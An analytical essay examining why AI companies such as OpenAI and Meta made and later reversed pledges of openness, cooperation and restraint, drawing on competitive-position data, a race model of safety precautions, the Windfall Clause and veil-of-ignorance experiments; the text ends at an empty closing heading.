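# AI lab pledges made before the lab knew whether it would lead or trail

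## The pledges, the companies and the competing explanations

AI companies and their founders have often made public pledges about how the companies will behave once the technology grows more powerful. Some promised to publish what they learn, some to help a rival that gets ahead of them, and some to hold back a system if it looks dangerous. These pledges may or may not be legally binding. Many of the best-known ones date from years when the company could not tell whether it would lead the field or trail it. Several companies changed course once they could tell. There are competing hypotheses about why. A common one is that such pledges follow competitive position rather than principle, so a company shares its work while it is behind and stops when it is ahead.

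Most of the evidence comes from two companies, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, it kept its models' weights and training methods private, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). In 2025 it announced its first open language model since 2019, which Fortune (2025) described as a big about-face. Meta became known in AI for giving its models away, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Four months later, Meta was promising to open a newer version of the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

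### What the companies promised

The three kinds of pledge concern openness, cooperation and restraint. On openness, OpenAI (2015) said that it would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open release in a July 2024 letter, covered in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). The standard example of a cooperation pledge is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 Charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead.

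Restraint means not releasing a model, or not training the next one. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it did not know what the social effects would be. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls that worry misplaced, but he still expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further". Like many restraint pledges, this is more a forecast than a commitment.

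The burden of each kind of pledge depends on whether the company leads or trails. Openness is hardest on a leader, because it has the most to give away. A promise to help whoever is ahead applies only when the company trails. So if pledges do follow position, a company that moves ahead should drop its openness and can keep its offer of help, while a company that falls behind should do the reverse. Restraint is harder to place, because a pause can lose a leader its lead or a trailing company its chance of catching up.

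### Open weights, open source and closed models

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further for their own purposes. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run it, sometimes under licence conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines a model as open source if the developer also releases the training data and code, so that others can study, change and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) accepts a detailed description of the data instead of the data itself. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own products or a paid interface, usually called an API.

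Companies use "open source" loosely, mostly to mean open weights. When Meta applied the term to Llama 2, its 2023 model, the Open Source Initiative objected that same month that the model did not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it (Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*). Foster's survey of licences in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that companies with fewer than 700 million users may use Llama for free, but may not train other language models on its output. Conditions of this kind are still common. Lambert notes that the licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model of 2026, requires firms that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million.

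Developers can also release a model's weights without disclosing how they made the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found some prominent open-weight developers quite opaque, while Writer, which does not release its weights, scored well. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 of papers, blog posts, code and patents but did not mention weights, so counting only the models that OpenAI later let people download would not quite test whether it kept its promise.

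### How to tell who is ahead

The frontier is the group of the most capable models available on a given date. A company's competitive position is how far its best model is ahead of or behind its rivals' best on that date, by a named measure. Both the date and the measure matter a good deal.

Two independent indices are widely used. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score, and it infers the benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took overlapping tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, scores 130 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and old scores can shift when new results come in.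 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the second, simpler index, a weighted average of nine tests, mainly of English text, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI puts it at 155.1, against 156.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Muse Spark's confidence interval, 151.5 to 163.7, almost covers those of the other two. On that evidence, nobody can say with confidence whether Meta was level or slightly behind in early April 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at 158.2. A claim that a company "was trailing" when it chose to open or close a model therefore needs a date, preferably to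 the month.

Scores are also hard to compare over longer periods. Artificial Analysis replaces tests that the top models have mastered, and the leaders scored 50 or below on version 4.0 of its index, VentureBeat reported, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Total scores can also hide uneven performance. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model that scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills. Epoch AI adds that the general gap may be understated, because some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the benchmarks.

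There is much less evidence about where labs stood when they made the early pledges. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied a recent version of the Artificial Analysis index to models from 2023, but they scored so close to the minimum that their order was mostly noise. One remedy is to compare models with the best of their own era. SemiAnalysis did this for 2023, setting the top result at 100, and got 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39.9 for Llama 2, so Meta was plainly behind when it released Llama 2 openly. Nothing comparable covers OpenAI's first years, when laboratories worked on games and robots as much as on language, so any claim about its rank then has to rest on publications and on what people said at the time. A company also knows its own unreleased models, which outsiders can seldom test, so the position it acts on may differ from its position on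 the indices.

### Three accounts of the same reversal

At least three explanations fit the case of a company that promises openness, takes the lead and then closes its models. Writers on the subject often conflate them.

In the first explanation, the regret account, the founders meant what they said. They did not know how they would rank, so the promise seemed to demand little of them and was perhaps wise, and they regretted it when keeping it began to require sacrifices. Economists describe people who choose a rule before they know their position under it as choosing behind a veil of uncertainty. OpenAI did call the outcome of its venture "uncertain" in 2015. Its co-chair Elon Musk defended sharing on safety grounds, arguing that the best defence against misuse is for as many people as possible to have AI (The Kurzweil Library, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*).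 By 2023 the company's view was that open-sourcing had been "just not wise", as quoted in Confino (2023), *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*.

The trailing account doesn't depend on uncertainty or regret, because it holds that the company knows it is behind and opens up to improve its position. The Star reported that skeptics saw Meta this way as early as 2024, saying it had come late and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. One mechanism is what Lambert and others call commoditizing a complement. A firm that earns money from advertising gains when the AI it uses alongside becomes cheap, and a free model lowers the price rivals can charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) likewise treats openness as a strategic choice whose return depends on the developer's competitive position. Companies that aren't trailing can also open up out of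 self-interest. Foster, who calls the general pattern "strategic market openness", cites Google's free toolkit TensorFlow, which drew customers to Google's computing hardware.

The hidden-plan account is the only one that involves bad faith. It holds that the founders intend from the start to close later but do not say so, perhaps because openness attracts researchers and goodwill in the meantime. Only private papers could establish this. But OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, so any plan to close that its founders concealed was hidden mainly between the end of 2015 and then.

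### Explanations that leave rank out

A company may stop releasing its models openly because it now thinks they are dangerous. The Charter's sentence on publishing fits this explanation. So does the argument, common since 2023, that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and the developer cannot fix the model after release. Beliefs about danger can also weaken, as Altman's did about GPT-2.

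Or Meta's business may have changed. Closed models earn money from usage fees, subscriptions and customisation, as *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* sets out, and releasing weights for free threatens all of this income. Zuckerberg used to say, as Entrepreneur reported, that open release did not undercut Meta because selling AI was not its business. By 2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 for less than the price of most comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta could still subsidise the model from advertising. Its old reason for openness had therefore weakened but not disappeared.

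Needing capital is different from wanting profit. In 2015 OpenAI said it had no need for a financial return, and its funders had committed $1 billion. By the time of its Charter, it expected to need "substantial resources". *Open for Business* (2023) follows the company from there to a for-profit arm in partnership with Microsoft and describes how its position on "open" shifted. Investors who pay for very large computers usually want the company to have something to sell.

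Government policy is another possible explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that in 2023 the Biden administration asked AI firms to secure their model weights, and that proposals to ban the release of sufficiently powerful weights circulated widely. The politics have since become more mixed. Nolan reported that when Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones and asked the US government to remove obstacles to them.

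### What each explanation predicts

The table applies to pledges of openness. For a promise to help a rival, the effects of rising and falling are swapped in the regret and trailing accounts.

| Explanation | The company rises | The company falls back | It holds a strong and a weak model at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Closes once the promise costs it a lead; earlier private papers show a real intention to share | Opens again, because the promise is cheap to keep | Closes the strong model, opens the weak one to honour part of the promise |
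| Trailing | Closes, with little sign of regret | Opens | Closes the strong model if it is near the frontier, opens the weak one |
| Hidden plan | Closes at a point the founders chose in private | Stays closed | Closes the strong model; may open the weak one for recruitment or goodwill |
| New beliefs about danger | Closes when its models pass a level it thinks dangerous, whatever its rank | Stays closed, since its models still grow more capable | Closes the strong model, opens the weak one if it thinks it harmless |
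| Changed business model | Closes if it has begun to sell access | No change until its source of income changes | Sells the strong model, gives the weak one away as a sample |
| Need for capital | Closes when it needs outside money | Stays closed, or closes further | Closes any model that can earn |
| Government pressure | Moves when governments act, along with rivals of other ranks | Moves only when governments act | Closes the models that a rule or request covers |

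A company's rise to the front is, on its own, weak evidence for any one explanation, because the company tends to have a more dangerous model, more to sell, larger bills and more attention from officials at about the same time. A fall is more useful evidence. A company that slips down the ranking usually still builds better models each year, so it should stay closed if fear of misuse made it close, and open if its rank did. The regret and trailing accounts predict much the same releases whether a company rises or falls. They can be told apart by whether the company knew its position when it made the promise, and by what its leaders told each other.

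The last column describes a common situation, and nearly every row contains the same prediction for it. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0. It scores the original GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI did not release in 2023, at 126.0. So OpenAI released the weights of a model that scored well above one it had earlier kept closed. A fixed view of how much capability is too dangerous to release cannot easily explain that. Rank can explain it, since gpt-oss-120b stood far behind OpenAI's own best model, but so can a belief that models of GPT-4's strength had turned out to be less dangerous than people feared.

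## Why a company that does not know its future rank promises more

The regret account relies on an idea from Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work in the economic study of politics. Buchanan and Tullock argue that self-interested people would agree to a constitution because they choose political rules before they know how those rules will affect them. A voter who helps choose a voting rule can't tell whether she will be in the majority or the minority on questions that come up ten years later. She expects to be in each some of the time, so the best rule for her is the one that suits an average member of the group. She will accept a rule that she knows will sometimes hurt her if she expects to gain from it overall.

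At this stage, Buchanan and Tullock add, a purely selfish person and a purely altruistic one may behave the same way, because both look for the rules that are best for the whole group. Their behaviour can diverge later, once each knows his own position. If the same holds for AI companies, outsiders can learn little from a generous early pledge about whether the founders are generous.

### The veil of uncertainty

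Brennan and Buchanan argue in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that the veil of uncertainty is thicker when a rule covers many different cases and lasts a long time. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in the support price of milk, which would almost surely make him poorer. But he might back a general rule against political interference in any price, because he cannot easily work out its overall effect on him. OpenAI's 2015 promise to encourage its researchers to publish resembled the general rule because it covered discoveries nobody had yet made and set no end date.

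The idea resembles two thought experiments. The economist John Harsanyi asked what kind of society a person would prefer if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class or talents. In both cases, the people doing the thinking know who they are and set that knowledge aside for the sake of fairness. Brennan and Buchanan instead describe ordinary people who really are uncertain, at least in part, about how a rule will affect them.

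Because of this difference, someone who accepted a rule only because he was uncertain about his position loses that reason when he learns it, while someone who accepted a principle by Rawls's reasoning still has the same reason to keep it, since he knew his position all along. Finding out whether people actually abandon the rule once they know their positions takes laboratory experiments.

A company's pledge also differs from a constitution in ways that weaken the argument. Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone must agree to a constitution. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* lists six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested person will back a rule that favours his own side. For example, he must be able to foresee the questions that will arise and get everyone else to accept the rule. The need for general agreement blocks most such attempts. But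 a company that writes its own pledge needs nobody's agreement, so it can include exceptions that it alone interprets. Its rivals also promise nothing in return. A citizen's wins and losses roughly even out over many votes, but a company may learn its rank once and keep it for years.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a lab is deciding whether to pledge openness. If it ends up trailing, the pledge gains it 4, in recruits, goodwill and outside help. If it ends up leading, keeping the pledge costs it 10, because rivals copy its best work. The lab puts its chance of leading at 20%. The pledge is then worth

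0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

so even a purely self-interested lab makes it. The value falls as the chance of leading, p, rises. It reaches zero when 4(1 − p) = 10p, which gives p = 4/14, or about 29%. A self-interested lab that rates its chances higher than that does not make the pledge.

Now suppose that the lab can break the pledge at a breach cost of 3, in lost reputation and departing staff. If it leads, it would rather lose 3 than 10, so it breaks the pledge. The pledge is now worth

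0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = +2.6

and the threshold rises to 4/7, or about 57%.

The smaller the penalty for breaking a pledge, the more labs make one and the less outsiders learn from it. Suppose many labs each race a single rival, and their chances of leading are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If no lab can break a pledge, 29% of them make one, and the few that go on to lead share their work. If the penalty for breaking a pledge is 3, 57% of labs make one, and every lab that goes on to lead breaks it. Only trailing labs then keep the pledge, and they gain from openness anyway. If there is no penalty, every lab with any chance of trailing makes a pledge, and outsiders learn almost nothing from it.

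The example also helps distinguish regret from a hidden plan to break the pledge. A lab with less than a 29% chance of leading gains from the pledge even if it intends to keep it, while a lab with a chance between 29% and 57% gains only if it expects to break the pledge once it leads. So if founders privately thought they had an even chance of leading and pledged openness, either they expected to break the pledge or they valued openness for its own sake. The timing of a break is less informative, because a lab that would face the same penalty later has no reason to break the pledge early, when it may still end up trailing and gain the 4.

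Caution makes a pledge of openness more attractive. Brennan and Buchanan expect people who are uncertain about their future to worry most about potentially disastrous results, and the pledge works a little like insurance because it helps the lab if it trails and hurts it if it leads. A cautious lab might therefore make the pledge even if its chance of leading were somewhat above 29%.

The pledge is worth most, the full 4, to a lab that is certain to trail, which is a problem for explaining early pledges by uncertainty. Uncertainty can explain why a lab that might lead would promise openness at all, and why it promises more than a lab that knows it will lead. But it cannot explain why such a lab would promise more than one that knows it is behind, which is the case that models of disclosure by leaders and laggards address.

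### A race in which knowledge adds danger

The worked example assumes how much a leader loses by keeping a pledge. For pledges of restraint, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives that loss from competition. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

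A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it does not mind who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the teams would do in equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three conditions:

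- No team knows any team's capability, including its own.
- Each team knows its own capability but not the others'.
- Every team knows every team's capability.

When none of the n teams knows anything about its rank, all of them choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if that team wins. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

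When everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader that is 0.5 or more ahead takes every precaution.

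For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that, throughout their model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether private or public knowledge is riskier depends on the setting. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

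The first row of the table shows how an honest pledge of restraint could fail. Two teams that know nothing both choose complete safety, so both could sincerely promise it. If they then learn each other's capabilities and may choose again, the same formulas show that the leader still chooses complete safety only if it is at least 1 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it cuts its precautions, and the cuts are largest when the race is closest.

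The size of a company's lead may therefore matter more than its rank for pledges of restraint. A company that stays cautious while far ahead has not shown that it would stay cautious in a close race. But the model is very simple. Teams choose only once, cannot make promises, and have no reputation to lose, so a leader faces no penalty for breaking an earlier pledge.

### Signing before anyone is winning

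If firms will agree to more while they are uncertain, it makes sense to ask them early. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) apply this reasoning to profits in *The Windfall Clause*, proposing that AI firms sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large future profits, meaning annual profits of roughly 1% or more of the world's total output. In their illustrative schedule, a firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice from there to 1%, 20% of the slice from 1% to 10%, and half of anything beyond. They found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the 20% slice. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) specify that the commitment should take effect before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits.

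Both versions estimate what signing would cost. Suppose a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and weighted by that 1% chance, the expected cost in 2019 is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The expected cost rises quickly as a firm's prospects improve. With a 20% chance, it is about $13 billion, and if the windfall is also ten years away instead of 41, it is about $340 billion.

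O'Keefe and colleagues expect a firm to gain goodwill, recruit more easily and face a lower risk of special taxes or expropriation as soon as it signs. Signing early also has a legal advantage. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, and courts judge their decisions by what they could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the commitment to the stock options that Facebook granted Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from those options before tax, but that does not make the original grant unreasonable. By the same reasoning, directors might find a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars much easier to defend while the money is a remote possibility than once it is likely.

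One objection is that no firm with a realistic chance of such profits would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues think the benefits could still outweigh the costs, but they accept that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to agree, so they see limited time to get firms to sign.

A firm that signs the pledge might later try to escape it. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike wrote that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the commitment for a single year. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a legal analysis, raises the worry that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a firm breaks the contract. In the worked example's terms, the cost of keeping the pledge grows with the prize, but the breach cost may not.

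Early promises are also hard to word. *Stable Agreements* explains that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes it hard for them to know what to agree on. An uncertain company may therefore be readier to make a pledge but word it vaguely, and it can abandon a vague pledge without anyone being able to prove a breach.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the commitment to the race model and reaches a more hopeful result. If the winner must give away part of the prize, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, so teams cut fewer corners. The paper compares a clause that firms choose before they know anyone's capability with one they choose afterwards. It concludes that firms would rarely want to abandon the early clause once they knew their positions.

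Suppose a leader would run a 50% risk of disaster without the clause and regards donating its winnings as 30% as bad as a disaster. If the clause commits every team to give away 59% of the prize, the leader chooses complete safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. Only a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway would be better off without the clause.

This result counts against the idea that companies always want to drop their pledges when they take the lead. But it depends on the promise being mutual. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they compare keeping it with having no clause, which would bring back the more dangerous race. A company that promises on its own to publish its research gets no such benefit from keeping its word. The result also applies only during the race. Once a firm has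 won safely, the danger has passed, and it would profit from keeping the whole prize if it could escape the contract.

### How uncertain the founders have to be

The main objection to applying these arguments to AI companies is that founders are seldom ignorant of their odds. OpenAI, for example, had so much funding from the start that its founders had little reason to think of it as an average entrant. Buchanan and Tullock accept the general point, writing that members of a group they know to be dominant have no economic reason to adopt rules that give everyone else an equal say.

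A company can gain from the pledge even if it is only partly uncertain about its future rank, provided that its chance of leading stays below the threshold. In the worked example, a lab can know that it is four times as likely to trail as to lead and still gain. Brennan and Buchanan also describe their veil as partial, and they say that real choices may approach complete uncertainty without reaching it. Armstrong and colleagues remarked in 2013 that AI organisations had a clear idea of their own resources but did not know how hard AI would be to build or which routes were most likely to succeed. A lab with plenty of money and talent could therefore still choose the wrong method.

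This reply depends on an accurate estimate of the threshold, which in turn depends on what the founders thought they would gain and lose from openness. The threshold can also change while a company's odds of leading stay the same. If AI becomes so much more profitable that the loss from sharing a lead rises from 10 to 40, the threshold for a lab that intends to keep its pledge falls from 29% to 9%. A lab with a steady 20% chance of leading would then regret its promise, even though its position relative to its rivals had not improved.

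## Experiments on keeping rules chosen before positions are known

The regret account assumes that people choose more generous rules when they do not know their position, and that some of them want to drop those rules once they learn it. Most experiments test only the first assumption. In a common design, some subjects make a decision before they learn their role in a game, and others make the same decision afterwards. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reviews this work and reports that several experiments found a difference between the two groups, while others found mixed effects or none. Where there was a difference, people who did not yet know their role tended to be more generous.

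People who choose a rule before knowing their own position do not always favour the weakest. In an experiment described in *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, 72 subjects divided 105 Polish zloty among three imaginary workers who had decoded one, two and four sheets of text. The subjects did not yet know how many sheets they would have to decode themselves. Of the 72, 42 paid strictly by the sheet, which gave the most productive worker more than half the money.

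### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested both claims in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some densely wooded and some sparse, and expected a bonus for every tree. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in most of the studies believed the others were human.

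Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or it could help the people with sparse fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

Almost three-quarters of participants who did not know their field chose to help the worst off, according to a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary by two of the researchers (Gabriel and McKee, 2023). Those who knew their field were more likely to choose the principle that benefited them.

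The table compares the two groups using odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who do not. If half of the people who know their field help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that about 72% of the other group do. The last column covers people who had a selfish reason to change their minds in a second round.

| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio for helping the worst off | Odds ratio for repeating the first choice |
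|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

For the second round, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. Some participants who had first chosen to help the worst off moved from a sparse field to a dense one. They were in roughly the position of a lab that promises openness, trails for a while and then takes the lead. In study 2, 66% of these participants who had first chosen without knowing their field stuck with helping the worst off, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

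Most people who had first chosen to maximize the total harvest switched principles after moving from a dense field to a sparse one. Only 29% of those who had chosen without knowing their position kept their principle, compared with 33% of those who had known it. Choosing without that knowledge therefore did not make people stick to whatever rule they had chosen.

These results bear on the difference between the regret and trailing accounts. Participants who knew their field was sparse and asked for help for sparse fields resemble a company that opens up because it knows it is behind. Of these participants, 70% switched once the principle stopped helping them. About a third of those who chose before knowing whether their field was sparse also switched, as the regret account would predict, but most did not.

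The gap between 66% and 30% does not prove that ignorance itself made people more loyal. Selfish people who knew that they had sparse fields stood to gain by choosing to help the worst off, so the second group probably contained more selfish people from the start. The sample was also small. Only 96 of the people who chose in ignorance in study 2 had a selfish reason to switch in either direction. The second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle, and the true rate of loyalty may well be lower when money is at stake.

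Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their first choice. In study 1, among those who had chosen without knowing their position, whether a person mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. In study 2, the odds of sticking to a choice that turned out to be against their interests were 4.8 times as high for people who had mentioned fairness. This fits the idea that people are more likely to keep a rule they accepted on principle than one they accepted as insurance against a bad position. But participants gave their explanations after the harvest, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

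### Imagining not to know

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used a veil closer to Rawls's, because their participants knew who they were throughout and only imagined not knowing. In seven experiments with 6,261 people, some participants first considered what they would want if they could turn out to be anyone affected by a decision, then answered an ordinary version of the same question. In the simpler experiments, a comparison group answered only the ordinary version.

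One experiment asked Americans to choose between a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India for $200 and one that would cure a single American. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) reports that one group of participants first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, and was then more likely to choose the Indian charity. Suttie's *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019) explains that the researchers picked one participant at random and sent $200 to the charity that person had chosen.

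Another of the experiments, with 735 people, suggests that the odds of ending up in each position affect people's judgements. Participants considered a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and others imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Afterwards, those who had imagined equal chances were more favourable to saving the pedestrians. If founders reason in the same way, those who think they will very probably lead are likely to make less generous promises than those who think any of several labs might lead.

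Nobody in these experiments gave up anything of their own. A later study of hospital ventilators comes a little closer to testing self-interest, because participants' own ages gave them a reason to favor one patient over the other. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. The larger of their two experiments had 1,256 participants. Among those aged 60 or over, 33% of the comparison group said yes, compared with 62% of those who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient. Among participants under 30, the two groups hardly differed, at 66% and 62%.

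The older participants thus accepted a policy that disadvantaged people their own age, even though they knew how old they were. However, only 37 of them had done the imagining exercise, they answered within minutes of it, and their answers did not affect who received a ventilator.

### Groups that lived under their own rule

The experiments of political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer go further, because people lost real money under the rule they had chosen. The series began as a test of Rawls's prediction that people who did not know their place in society would agree to make the worst-off person as well off as possible (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey 1987, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*). *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports 98 experiments with groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

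Each group of five discussed which rule to use for distributing income among themselves. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality. In most of the experiments, the researchers then assigned incomes at random from a distribution that fitted the chosen rule.

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, and one chose Rawls's principle. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups in the paper's baseline. The agents received only symbolic payments, so the replication provides little evidence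 on whether anyone keeps a promise that goes against their interests.

In 28 of the human experiments, the students then earned their money by correcting spelling mistakes. Eighteen of the groups had chosen their own rule, and the experimenters had imposed the guaranteed minimum on the other ten. The students did not know beforehand what the work would be, so they could not tell whether they would be good at it. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring the others up to the minimum.

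Support for the rule hardly changed once the students learned their positions. Of 105 students, 68 ranked the guaranteed minimum first before the work began, and 66 did so after the last round. The average satisfaction of those who paid the taxes was 3.98 before and 4.00 after. But among 101 students whose answers Frohlich and Oppenheimer could follow, 18 ended less satisfied and 21 more satisfied.

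This appears to be evidence against regret, but the experimenters collected the tax, so a student who had come to dislike the rule could only complain in a questionnaire or work less. The higher earners did not work less. In groups that had chosen their rule, they found 7.5 mistakes in the first round and 8.3 in the last.

In groups with an imposed rule, however, the corresponding figures were almost the same, 7.5 and 8.2. Agreeing to the rule in advance therefore made no visible difference to how hard the higher earners, who paid for it, worked. It did seem to affect the people who gained from the rule, whose output rose from 3.7 to 5.4 in the groups that had chosen it and stayed at about 3 in the others. The result for the higher earners is more relevant to AI labs, because the leading lab is the one that gives something up under a pledge of openness.

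### Agreements that nobody enforces

An AI company can usually abandon a voluntary pledge. A group of economists has studied this situation by letting people agree on a rule before they know their positions, then leaving them free to ignore it. In *The social contract in the laboratory*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015) found that people are likely to comply voluntarily with a rule that goes against their interests if they took part in the same agreement as the people they are dealing with.

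*Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice*, which reviews this line of work, adds that the people who kept to the rule were those who expected others to. That does not establish which came first. People may comply because they trust others to comply, or they may assume that others will do what they themselves already intend to do.

Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Distributive Justice in the Lab*, compared an actual agreement with a private thought experiment about the veil of ignorance. They used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. In their version, the players had earned the money, and the dictator could also take some from the other player. They concluded that actual agreement is what motivates people to follow a fair rule.

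If this also holds for companies, a lab's pledge to the world is a weak promise, because its rivals have agreed to nothing and the lab has no particular reason to expect them to share their work. Bova and colleagues' result for a windfall clause that every competitor signs is consistent with this. The founders' promises to one another should last longer, but even those may weaken as the company grows, because the executives and investors who later decide whether to keep a pledge often didn't make it.

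### What a closer experiment would look like

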